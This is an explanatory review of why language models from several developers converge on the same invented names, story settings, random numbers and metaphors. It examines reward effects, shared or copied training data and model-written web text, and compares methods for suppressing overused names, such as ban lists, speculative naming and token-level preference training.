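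A preference for original answers might similarly favour certain names. Elara is rare enough to seem fresh the first time a reader sees it, and VICE jokes that it doesn't bring a "middle-school bully" to mind. Annotators compare answers to one request at a time, so a name can seem original in every comparison even if the model uses it constantly. But originality can't explain every common answer. In Parikh's one-word tests, the most common answer to "Pick a word" was "serendipity", but the most common colour was blue and the most common tree was oak.

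Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models write about lighthouses because the subject is safe. OLMo 3 rarely produces inappropriate content, even though its post-training stories include a lot of fan fiction and adult material. They conjecture that alignment training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. A model asked to "Write a story" would then fall back on the harmless stories in its training data, including those about lighthouse keepers.

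The conjecture fits the settings of these stories. Clockmakers, bakers, innkeepers and librarians belong to quiet, mostly old-fashioned places where little could offend anyone, and no film studio owns Elias the keeper. The source with the highest share of stories containing a core word is also a safety dataset, drawn from WildGuardMix, which developers use to teach models how to handle harmful requests. But that share, 22.8%, is only 23 of 101 stories, and the share is almost as high (20.4%) in the data for following several instructions at once, which has little to do with safety.

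Avoidance would also have to be extremely broad to produce the lighthouse stories alone. Core words occur in 3.9% of the post-training stories but in 88.3% of the stories from the four models. A model that dropped unsafe stories and imitated the rest in proportion would have to drop about 96% of all the post-training stories to reach that figure. OLMo's own share may differ from the four-model average, but most of the training stories would still have to count as unsafe. Something else, such as sharpening, must therefore add to the effect.

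The conjecture doesn't explain why a safe story would be set in a lighthouse rather than on a farm or in a school. Hamilton and Mimno leave the whole question to future work. One test would be to give a reward model pairs of equally well-written stories, one set in a lighthouse and the other containing a copyrighted character, and compare the scores. Another would be to train the same model with and without the safety data and compare how often lighthouses appear in each version's stories.

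### Source characters and the sound of names

Other explanations attribute the names to a particular source. Read suggests video games, because *World of Warcraft* has a character called Lilian Voss and *Star Wars: The Old Republic* has one called Elara Dorne. Fans have written huge numbers of wiki pages and guides about both games, so these names could be much more common in training text than in novels.

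Read also cites two people who examined the internals of Gemma, one of Google's open models. They found that "character names", "science fiction" and "fantasy" were closely linked to a component that responds to text about *World of Warcraft*. One might expect any model trained on text about the game to connect it with fantasy names, so this finding doesn't show that the name Voss came from there. To test that, researchers could switch off the component and count how often the name still appears, or train a model without text about the game.

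Models also seem to recombine parts of names, whereas a name taken from a single source character would probably stay whole. Read lists Elara Vex, Elena Voss and Elias Vance alongside Elara Voss, and other story elements recur with them. The character is often a physicist on the verge of a discovery, investigating an "anomaly", and the name Erebus appears for a project, a mining colony or a rogue AI. This looks more like a general pattern for science fiction than a memory of either game.

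The name Elias Thorne doesn't seem to come from a famous character either. Cole reports that Daniel May, a software engineer, found no searches for the name on Google Trends before late 2025. A well-known character would have attracted searches earlier, but the name could still come from a little-read book or web page.

Guillaume Laforge looked for the surname Thorne in science fiction datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. According to *The Ghost Couple*, which summarises his blog post, he found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions and concluded that such names are overrepresented in the training data. The mentions average almost eight per description, so they refer to far fewer than 204 characters. *The Ghost Couple* does not date the descriptions. If some are from 2023 or later, a chatbot may have written them, and the name could have spread from models to the data rather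 than the reverse.

Laforge's explanation also covers only the surname. He did not find "Aris Thorne" as a fixed combination, but Gemini 2.5 Flash used the full name in 93% of its replies. *The Ghost Couple* accepts that the training data may have contributed but argues that something else must have fixed the two names together.

According to *The Ghost Couple*, the name researcher Laura Wattenberg explains the favourites by their sound. She was speaking to AARP about American baby names, not AI, and said that people like names that are "very light and very smooth", such as Liam and Noah. Elara, Elias, Elena, Mara and Amara also fit that description, with many vowels and few hard consonants. If models learned the same taste, smooth names should dominate.

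The sounds that models favor in names vary with the character. Voss found that every spaceship pilot named by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a first name beginning with K or Z. *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs*, an informal test posted on Hugging Face, asked models to continue a dark fantasy story about a cultist, and Qwen chose a name beginning with K almost a third of the time. Models seem to match the sound of a name to the genre and role, much as human writers do. Sound can explain why a heroine is more likely to be called Elara than Mildred, but not why models choose Elara so much more often than similar-sounding names.

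*The Ghost Couple* also mentions Michael Wagner, who noticed that Claude often used the name Dr. Sarah Chen and attributed this to RLHF and token efficiency. On this account, models are more likely to use names that take few tokens. But John Smith would take just as few, and none of the nine Claude versions used Sarah Chen in more than 13% of replies to the single-expert prompts.

### A reward for goblins

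OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a particular reward led the company's models to keep putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions asked the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instructions could explain part of the difference, since they invite whimsical language.

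To find out whether training was involved, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Within each task, Codex compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison was within tasks, this can't simply reflect some tasks being better suited to goblins. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

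OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures increased during training by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI concludes that the model carried the habit over from one setting to the other. It says habits can also spread when developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A word that one reward favoured can then enter the general training data, where a later model learns it by imitation.

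GPT-5.5's behavior fits this second route. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the model's SFT data, and GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5's training had already begun when OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

The evidence for the reward's role is good, but OpenAI does not describe a controlled experiment. Training the same model with and without the reward would show how many of the goblin mentions the reward caused. OpenAI also does not explain why the model favored goblins over other creatures. Presumably some playful answers already mentioned goblins and scored well, and training then made the word more common.

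Unlike typicality bias, this kind of explanation doesn't require the favoured word to be common or familiar beforehand. If it is right, answers containing the favourite should receive higher rewards than other answers to the same request. Researchers could test this for the lighthouse by checking whether the accepted stories in OLMo 3's preference data mention it more often than the rejected ones.

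### What could have been predicted before training

Someone who had seen only Ansari's base models could have predicted that the tuned models would avoid the endpoints and would mostly favour 3 and 7 on the two shortest ranges. Earlier comparisons of base and chat models also gave good reason to expect the tuned models' answers to be more concentrated.

How concentrated the answers would become was much harder to predict. The base versions of gemma-3-4b and SmolLM2 were about equally close to uniform, but after tuning, gemma-3-4b nearly always gave one answer, while SmolLM2 still spread its answers widely. The base models also gave no sign that tuned models would avoid round numbers, although someone who expected tuning to reward random-looking answers could have predicted that avoidance.

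On wider ranges, the winning number was largely unpredictable. When choosing from 1 to 30, three of the 15 tuned models kept their base model's favourite. Seven favoured 17, but there was no good reason to predict 17 before seeing the tuned models. A number's position in the range didn't reliably predict the winner either. The favourites from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 20 were 7 and 14, both 70% of the maximum. The same rule would predict 21 from 1 to 30 and 70 from 1 to 100, but the leading numbers were 17 and 42.

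Even after training, tiny numerical differences sometimes decide the winner. Ansari ran some of the models on two computers that stored numbers in different formats, using the same weights and prompts and always taking the most likely token. The two computers produced the same favourite in 117 of 125 comparisons. They disagreed when the top two candidates were nearly tied and rounding changed which came first.

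Names are harder still to predict, because there are far more candidates and the favourite depends on the character's role. Even Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on the same day, differed widely in how often they used the name Elena Vasquez. Knowing the rewards would help, as the goblin case shows, but only if the developer knew which words to check. OpenAI started with "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them, and found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" only afterwards.

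## How models from different developers come to share favourites

OpenAI's goblin reward can explain a habit of OpenAI's own models, but models from four developers write about lighthouses. Concentration within each model doesn't explain why they share this setting, because each could have settled on a different one.

### How closely the answers agree

*Artificial Hivemind* compares 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests that people had made to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection. The study scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of different models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

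The lower end of this range may reflect little more than a shared topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. They also note that the groups of 50 similar answers came from about eight models on average, but would have come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, so answers still depend a good deal on which model wrote them.

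The clearest example of agreement comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* describes two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from 43 of the study's open-weight models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so at least 35 of the 43 models used a river in most of their answers. A river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models.

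People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models may agree on this metaphor no more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that a model had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests. They found that different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did, even after adjusting for how the answers were structured. Parikh's one-word tests gave a similar result, so on some tasks the models agree more than people do.

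### Shared preference data and chat logs

Developers may train their models on the same public data. OLMo 3's use of such data is easy to check. Hamilton and Mimno found about 59,000 stories derived from WildChat in its post-training data, and 341 from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One of their eleven core words, such as "lighthouse" or "Elias", occurs in 13.8% of the UltraFeedback stories and about 3% of the WildChat ones. WildChat still supplies far more stories with these words because it is much larger.

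Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models were trained on preference data of this kind. Anyone can download the two datasets, but the claim is a guess for closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish what they train on. OpenAI would also have little need for WildChat, since it has its own records of ChatGPT conversations.

If all four models had learned from the same stories, they would probably favour the same names. OLMo's preferences follow its data in that its stories rank the three core names in the same order as the fiction in its post-training data, with Elara the most common, then Elias, then Mara. The gaps between the names are wider in OLMo's stories. Raising the frequencies in the data to a power of about 2.7 roughly reproduces those gaps, which is consistent with sharpening, but three names are too few to establish a pattern.

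The other models rank the names differently. GPT-5.4-Mini uses Mara about 12 times as often as Elias and nearly 100 times as often as Elara. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite uses Elias about 70 times as often as Elara and almost never uses Mara. Shared stories might still explain the lighthouse, but explaining these different name preferences requires some further difference in training.

Different favourites don't rule out shared data, however. Google's gemma-3-4b and gemma-3-1b presumably learned from much of the same data, yet their favourite numbers differ.

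### Training on another model's output

Some developers train their models on text generated by a competitor's model. OLMo 3's Think line, for example, learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A favourite could spread this way even if the two developers had no other data in common.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, traced one name that spread this way. They studied 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents written by Claude. The documents contained invented facts about five unrelated subjects, including cake baking and Roman concrete. Those researchers had fine-tuned four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba separately on each subject.

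To find out what the models had learned, Brzozowski and colleagues used a method they call Contrastive Decoding Diffing. It compares the fine-tuned model's token probabilities with those of the same model before fine-tuning. The model receives no question, only an opening such as "The" or "In", or nothing at all, so the prompt doesn't suggest a subject. Each possible next token x then gets the score

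log score(x) = (1 + β) log p_after(x) − β log p_before(x)

where p_after and p_before are its probabilities after and before fine-tuning. With β = 1, as in the main tests, the score is p_after² / p_before. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "Elena" from 0.004 to 0.04, while another word stayed at 0.2. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so "Elena" becomes twice as likely as the other word instead of a fifth as likely. To keep the text plausible, the method discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability after fine-tuning.

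An expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the generated texts for all five subjects. She was a baking researcher in one, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another and a materials chemist in a third. The table compares how often her name occurs in the training documents and in the generated texts, with 200 texts per subject.

| Subject | Training documents | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
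| Approval of a drug for ALS | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| A comment convention in software | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| An abortion referendum in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

In four of the subjects, the name clearly passed from Claude's text into other developers' models. The cake-baking result doesn't fit this pattern, because the name is almost absent from the training documents. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of Claude may have added it when rewriting the documents, in text they didn't count. The released files aren't enough to check this.

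The method amplifies whatever fine-tuning changed, so the name could be much rarer in ordinary replies. Without the amplification, the average score for recovering the invented facts fell from 3.49 to 1.82 out of 5 for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The training text for four of the subjects was also far more repetitive than OLMo 3's post-training stories, few of which contain any core word. The experiment therefore shows that a favourite can pass from one developer's model to another's, but not that any commercial model got its favourites this way.

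Much less repetition may be enough if the receiving model already leans towards the answer. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,000 examples, including a few dozen metaphors. In an earlier run, they had identified the model's preferred comparison for each of five topics. Adding one example of that comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92% of the model's metaphors, depending on the topic.

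Training on a single implausible metaphor, which compared time to a sandwich, had no such effect, and the model still most often chose a river. But the sandwich did take hold after five to seven copies, and the name Elena Rodriguez took hold in models from three companies. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies favourites but doesn't introduce them is therefore too strong. Their result suggests that copying spreads some favourites much more easily than others.

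### Model-written text on the web

Developers may also train on model-written text unintentionally, because web pages written by chatbots can enter the training data for later base models. If this were an important cause, newer base models should be more skewed toward the shared favourites than older ones, and names favoured by one model family should also turn up in others.

There is plenty of such text. *The Ghost Couple* reports 460 web addresses whose search results mention both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and 816 that mention Elara Voss. Filtering by date won't remove all of it. The fake papers on Zenodo are dated 2020 to 2023, but the server's records show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. A developer who relied on the stated dates would mistake many of them for papers older than ChatGPT.

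OLMo 3's pre-training data seems to have contained little model-written fiction. Hamilton and Mimno used a classifier to find fiction in the web text. Even if every Elara in the text it selected came from stories like those they generated, such stories would make up only about 0.1% of that text. Their share of the actual fiction could be several times higher, because the classifier also let in non-fiction. Newer collections of web pages probably contain more model-written fiction.

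A search found no study that trained the same base model with and without model-written web text and compared the two versions' favourites. The nearest evidence is that Qwen3-8B's base model needed less prompting than those of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 to give repetitive metaphors. Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pre-training data may have included more chatbot-style text, but they did not examine that data. Ansari's results for random numbers don't show a general decline in uniformity from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Among four pairs of base models of similar size, the Qwen3 model was less uniform than its predecessor in only one.

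Changes in chat models are also mixed. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the most common one-word answers over successive releases. On Parikh's measure of how surprising a model's answers are, Gemini fell from 2.11 (2.5 Pro) to 1.13 (3.6 Flash). Claude fell from 2.29 (3 Haiku) to 1.00 (Opus 4.5), but Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Across all the developers, Parikh found no trend after allowing for model size. Changes in post-training could explain a move in either direction, so these scores are weak evidence about web text.

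### Similar choices without copying

Models could also arrive at the same favourites independently. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) argues that models with similar architectures, training objectives and alignment procedures may converge even if developers train them separately.

Fortier and colleagues tested part of this idea on base models, which have had no instruction or preference training. Llama's base model gave varied answers when the prompt was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Clear favourites appeared when they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front. The table gives each model's most common comparison with this prompt, and its share of 100 metaphors.

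| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three models shared a favourite comparison for doubt and another for language, and two shared one for time. People were writing "time is a thief" long before chatbots existed, so the models could have learned it from human writing, though a few sentences typical of a chatbot may also have entered their pre-training data.

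Post-training can then bring out these preferences without supplying them. In another run, Fortier and colleagues gave Llama's base model 30 example metaphors that avoided all five topics and the comparisons under study. The model still developed a clear favourite for four of the five topics. Claude had written the examples, so they may have passed on some of its style, but not the winning comparisons. This could explain why Parikh found that, in three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved models further than any other step towards the answers that most chat models give. Copying answers from other chat models during SFT would explain it equally well.

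Although models learn from shared human text, the answer they favour in a category is usually not the most common one in that text. Parikh compared the answers that models gave in 96 categories, and the leading answer was the most frequent of them in general text in only 14. For example, models almost always name carrot as a vegetable, although potato is a more common word. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answers would have averaged 12% of replies instead of 63%. The test is crude, because people mention potatoes for many reasons besides naming a vegetable. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues also found that frequency in pre-training text alone did not predict which metaphors models favoured.

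Similarities between annotators could explain the rest. Preference tuning can turn a slight preference into near certainty, so if two companies' annotators lean the same way, their models may end up with the same favourite. But the preference must be strong enough to show up in both companies' comparisons. Suppose 52.5% of potential annotators prefer one answer to another, and each company asks 25 of them. Each company then has about a 40% chance of finding a majority for the less popular answer. Such narrow preferences are common. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, and people often disagreed about which was better.

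### What the differences suggest

The random numbers that models choose fit independent convergence well. On the shortest ranges, tuned models mostly agree on 3 and 7, which base models already favour. On wider ranges, base models favour their top numbers only slightly, so small differences in training could produce different favourites. A model trained on many of GPT-4o's random numbers should pick up its preference for 42, even though that preference is arbitrary, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B favour other numbers. Direct copying therefore seems unlikely to explain much, though training data may contain too few random-number requests to pass on a preference.

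Invented names are a better test of copying, because there are so many possible names that two developers' models would rarely share a favourite by chance. The main model families favour different names, which is evidence against a single dataset or source model determining them all. But OLMo seems to have inherited its preference for Elara from ChatGPT, since most of its post-training stories derive from ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4-Mini now mostly uses Mara, so OLMo may have kept a name that newer GPT models have largely dropped.

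If web text becomes a major influence, the model families' favourite names should start to mix. *The Ghost Couple* describes one fabricated paper that already lists Gemini's Aris Thorne and Claude's Elena Vasquez as co-authors. If a new base model from another developer favoured either name, that would be good evidence that names spread this way, provided the developer had not trained it directly on chatbot output.

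Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that favourite names also change with the language of the request. Shared English datasets would make models agree most in English, whereas independent convergence would produce favourites that suit each language's own texts and annotators. Copying from another model could also preserve language differences if the copied text covered several languages. Because a change of name alone fits more than one of these explanations, researchers would need to compare how much different developers' models agree within each language.

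Models also differ in how much they repeat themselves. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions and measured how often all ten had essentially the same meaning. The rate was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. These models differ in size as well as developer, but whatever they have in common has not made them equally repetitive. Developers' choices matter in Parikh's data too, where models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than would be expected from their general habits.

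The lighthouse remains the hardest case to explain because it is rare in novels, yet models that produce different names still produce lighthouses. Qwen3's base model favoured a lighthouse as a metaphor for hope, which suggests that the image is readily available before post-training, though not that the model would choose it as a story setting. Researchers could look for the source by training two different base models on each of two instruction datasets separately. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a similar design to study the origins of cognitive biases. If both base models produced lighthouses only after training on one particular dataset, the likely cause would be shared or copied examples. If they did so after training on either dataset, even with every lighthouse removed from the data, the preference would probably come from pre-training.

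## What happens when a favourite is banned or trained away

If a model overuses a name because of something particular to that name, such as a popular game character who has it, banning the name should leave the model's other choices as varied as those in ordinary fiction. If the model concentrates its probability on one name whatever the candidates are, another name should take over. Displacement is this shift of probability to a new favourite when the old one is unavailable.

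Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked for displacement in 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. For each story, the model received five things, as words or pictograms, and had to include them in a fixed order. The stories contained 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names. The study counts 20 models, but only eleven are distinct, because it lists the same model separately for text and image input and for reasoning on and off. The eleven include Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a version of Gemma already trained against clichés.

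When the models named characters freely, two characters drawn from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Picking at random from about 14 equally likely names would give the same rate. This average and most of those below exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which named very few characters.

Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in each of the four languages. But on average, two languages shared only about nine of their 50 most common names (a Jaccard index of 0.094), so a ban list drawn up for English would miss most of the favourites in German.

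### Banning a model's 20 most common names

The study compared eight strategies, including doing nothing. In the ban, each model received a list of its own 20 most common names and was told not to use them. Another strategy only asked the model to avoid clichéd names. In a third, a reviewing model checked each story's names against a database and requested a rewrite if any name had become too common. The table shows seven of the eight strategies. Its third column gives the probability of a match on a name that was not an old favourite. An old favourite is any name that made up at least 2% of that model's characters before any intervention.

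| Strategy | Share of the most common name | Matches on other names | Real names, English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20.9% | 0.2% | 52% |
| Request to avoid clichés | 22.8% | 0.5% | 46% |
| Ban on 20 names | 7.9% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Placeholders, named afterwards | 10.2% | 1.1% | 39% |
| Reviewing model | 5.0% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Several name sets, common names penalised | 3.4% | 0.4% | 44% |
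| Several name sets, common names rejected | 2.6% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban cut the probability of a match on an old favourite from 7.03% to 0.21%, while the probability of a match on any other name rose from about 0.24% to 1.42%. The total fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, and most of what remained came from names that had not been favourites before.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues' statement that the new names "concentrate just as heavily" as the old ones is true of only some models. In about 200 stories, Gemma 3 27B went from 68 characters called Tiber to 44 called Hemlock and 36 called Fitzwilliam. Ministral 3 14B went from 30 called Elias to 42 called Veyra, yet its overall collision probability fell by almost half. The clearest failure was Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters. With the ban list in its prompt, it produced 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine, perhaps because a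 list of forbidden names implies that characters should have names.

Some increase in matches on other names is unavoidable, because every character who would have been Elara now needs a different name. Suppose the banned names had belonged to 60% of characters, which is plausible because the top five alone accounted for 46%. If the remaining names kept their relative frequencies, each would become 2.5 times as common, and the chance of a match on them would rise by a factor of 2.5², or 6.25, from 0.0024 to 0.015. This is close to the measured 0.0142. But a name that started below 2% would stay below 5%, whereas the most common name under the ban averaged 7.9%. Some of the new favourites therefore probably gained much more than a proportional share.

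The new names were also more unusual. The researchers checked first names against civil registers, such as the American records for 1880 to 2008. Under the ban, the share of characters with a registered name fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German ones. Part of this drop comes from banning Leo and Elias, which are real names. However, the strategy that rejected common names also excluded Leo and Elias, and under it the shares were 44% in English and 42% in German. The ban itself therefore seems to have pushed models towards invented names.

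### Instructions, reasoning and pictures

Asking models to avoid clichés had no clear effect. Collision probability rose by 0.011 on average (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.026), and it rose in 13 of the 20 models. A model has no record of how often it has used Elara in other conversations, which may be why a specific list works better than a general warning.

Reasoning didn't help either. In all four comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the collision probability was 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher with reasoning on.

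Replacing words with pictures sometimes made a large difference. Qwen 3.5 9B had a collision probability of 13.5% when it received the five things as words and 1.4% when it received pictograms. The probability was lower with pictures in four of five comparisons and unchanged in Gemma. Each figure comes from a single run of about 200 stories, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. But the Qwen result shows that a favourite can depend heavily on the form of a request, even when the content is the same.

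### Choosing from several sets of names

The most effective strategy separates naming the characters from writing the story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call it speculative naming, and its strict version works as follows:

1. The model writes the story with numbered placeholders instead of names.
2. The model proposes five sets of names for the placeholders and states a probability for each set.
3. A program scores each proposed name. The score is the larger of two shares: the name's share of characters in that model's ordinary stories, and its share in the current run so far.
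4. The program rejects every set that contains a name with a score of 2% or more, then takes the remaining set with the highest stated probability. If it has rejected all five, it takes the set with the lowest total score.
5. The program inserts the names into the story and adds them to the running count.

A softer version never rejects a set outright. It draws set i with probability

P(i) ∝ p(i) × exp(−λ s(i))

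where p(i) is the stated probability, s(i) is the total score of the names in the set, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives a set containing Elara a probability of 0.5 and a fresher set 0.1, and their scores are 0.18 and 0.01. At λ = 10, the weights are 0.083 and 0.090, so the fresher set becomes slightly more likely even though the model preferred the other by five to one.

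The strict version reduced the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4% but used about 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. Most of the improvement came from the prompting method. With λ set to 0, the program ignores the scores and draws from the model's stated probabilities, which is Zhang, Yu and colleagues' verbalized sampling applied to names. This alone reduced the collision probability to 0.8%. Using placeholders without requesting several sets to choose from reduced it by only about 60%.

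The running count targets favourites that remain common even when the model is asked for alternatives. With λ at 0, Elara remained Qwen 3.5 9B's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. With the count in use, Elara became less common and Kaelen took the lead, at 4% to 6%. The count begins only after 50 names. Under the strict version, collision probability averaged 1.2% early in a run and 0.3% later, and new names accounted for the whole difference.

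The 0.4% figure depends on treating Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. The strict version's collision probability is 1.0% when only first names are counted, barely below the reviewing model's 1.1%. Between 39% and 43% of the names chosen by this method had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% normally. Gemini's most common names under the strict version were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. The paper describes the scoring as based on first names in one place and on full names in another, but the repetition of Kaelen suggests that a new surname could get a name past the threshold.

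Changing the names had little effect on the rest of the story. Vocabulary variety stayed almost the same, and the softer version lowered the average similarity between stories by only 0.013. When the researchers dropped the five required things from the prompt, average similarity rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and adding a request to avoid clichés barely changed that (0.309). They did not test speculative naming without the five things.

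### What readers thought

This method is designed to reduce collision probability, so a low figure is not evidence that the stories improved. The researchers therefore asked three readers to compare 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced each. One reader was the paper's first author, and the other two were students with no connection to the project. For each pair, the readers chose the more creative story, the one they would rather read, and the one with more natural names.

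In the 12 pairs comparing strict speculative naming with no intervention, the majority found the speculative names more natural in six and the ordinary names more natural in two, and four pairs were tied. A split of six to two is quite likely by chance (p = 0.29). On creativity, the majority favoured the ordinary stories in seven of the ten decided pairs, which is also weak evidence. The only result below the usual 5% threshold favoured the reviewing model, whose stories readers preferred to the ordinary ones in eight of nine decided pairs. But with three comparisons and three questions, there were nine chances for such a result to appear by luck. The test can rule out a disastrous loss of quality, but it is too small to show which method readers prefer.

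### Training a model not to use certain phrases

A ban in the prompt has to name the forbidden items, and naming them may affect what the model writes. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that avoid this. The first step is to compare a model's stories with human writing to find the words and phrases it overuses. The small model gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as ordinary human text does.

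Their first method leaves the model unchanged and changes how tokens are drawn. Whenever a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to where the phrase began, multiplies the probability of its first token by 10^(−10s), and draws again. The strength s runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.0099, but it may still be the most likely token if the user has asked for an essay on tapestries and the banned word is "tapestry". At full strength, the method removed every banned phrase, but going back slowed generation by 69% to 96%.

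The second method trains the ban into the model's weights. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the accepted ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". If Δ is an accepted token's logit minus the rejected token's, and m is the required margin, that pair contributes

w × log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where w = (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1

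The loss averages these contributions over the accepted tokens. Once an accepted token's logit exceeds the rejected token's by m, its weight w is zero and training stops increasing its lead. At the default margin of 2, the accepted token is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the rejected one. Further penalties keep the logits close to their original values, especially for tokens that are neither accepted nor rejected.

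Paech and colleagues compared this method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), with DPO on the same examples. The table gives their results for gemma-3-12b. GPT-5 scored the writing quality. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model's score set to 100.

| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
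| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The method used to remove a favourite affects how much variety is left. DPO trains on one accepted token at a time and lets the logits drift much further than FTPO does, and the model's vocabulary shrank as the ban list grew. FTPO had a similar problem without its safeguards. When its margin was raised to 16, which effectively removed the cut-off, the model stopped using 98% of the banned phrases but began repeating single words.

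These results leave displacement largely unmeasured. The percentage of banned phrases removed doesn't count new favourites, and lexical diversity covers the whole vocabulary, so a single new name would hardly affect it. Paech and colleagues anticipated the problem. Their software can repeat the search for overused phrases after a ban, and according to a comment in its settings, extra rounds catch those that emerge later. But the published settings for the 2,000-phrase list add no new phrases in those rounds.

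Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 27B with this training. Its collision probability was 4.4%, about half the ordinary version's 9.1%, and Elara was no longer among its three most common names. They report that new favourites had replaced the suppressed ones. The published counts show this less clearly, because Tiber was still the most common name, though the trained version gave it to 47 characters and the ordinary version to 68. When the trained model also received a ban list, it named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

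### Training towards a whole distribution

Instead of lowering the probability of chosen items, a developer can specify how often every answer should appear. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, did this with three chat models that are now old. For a target distribution q, they trained the model's distribution π to minimise

L = −Σ q(y) log π(y)

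which is lowest when π equals q. A new favourite would raise this loss as much as an old one with the same probabilities, so displacement brings no advantage.

The target distribution was uniform for numbers from 1 to 10. For first names, it was a sample of 200 names given to American babies in 2022. The table converts the published entropies, each based on 1,000 draws, into effective numbers of equally likely answers.

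| Model | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Names, before | Names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3.2 | 9.8 | 24 | 296 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.9 | 9.9 | 26 | 340 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 10.0 | 56 | 324 |

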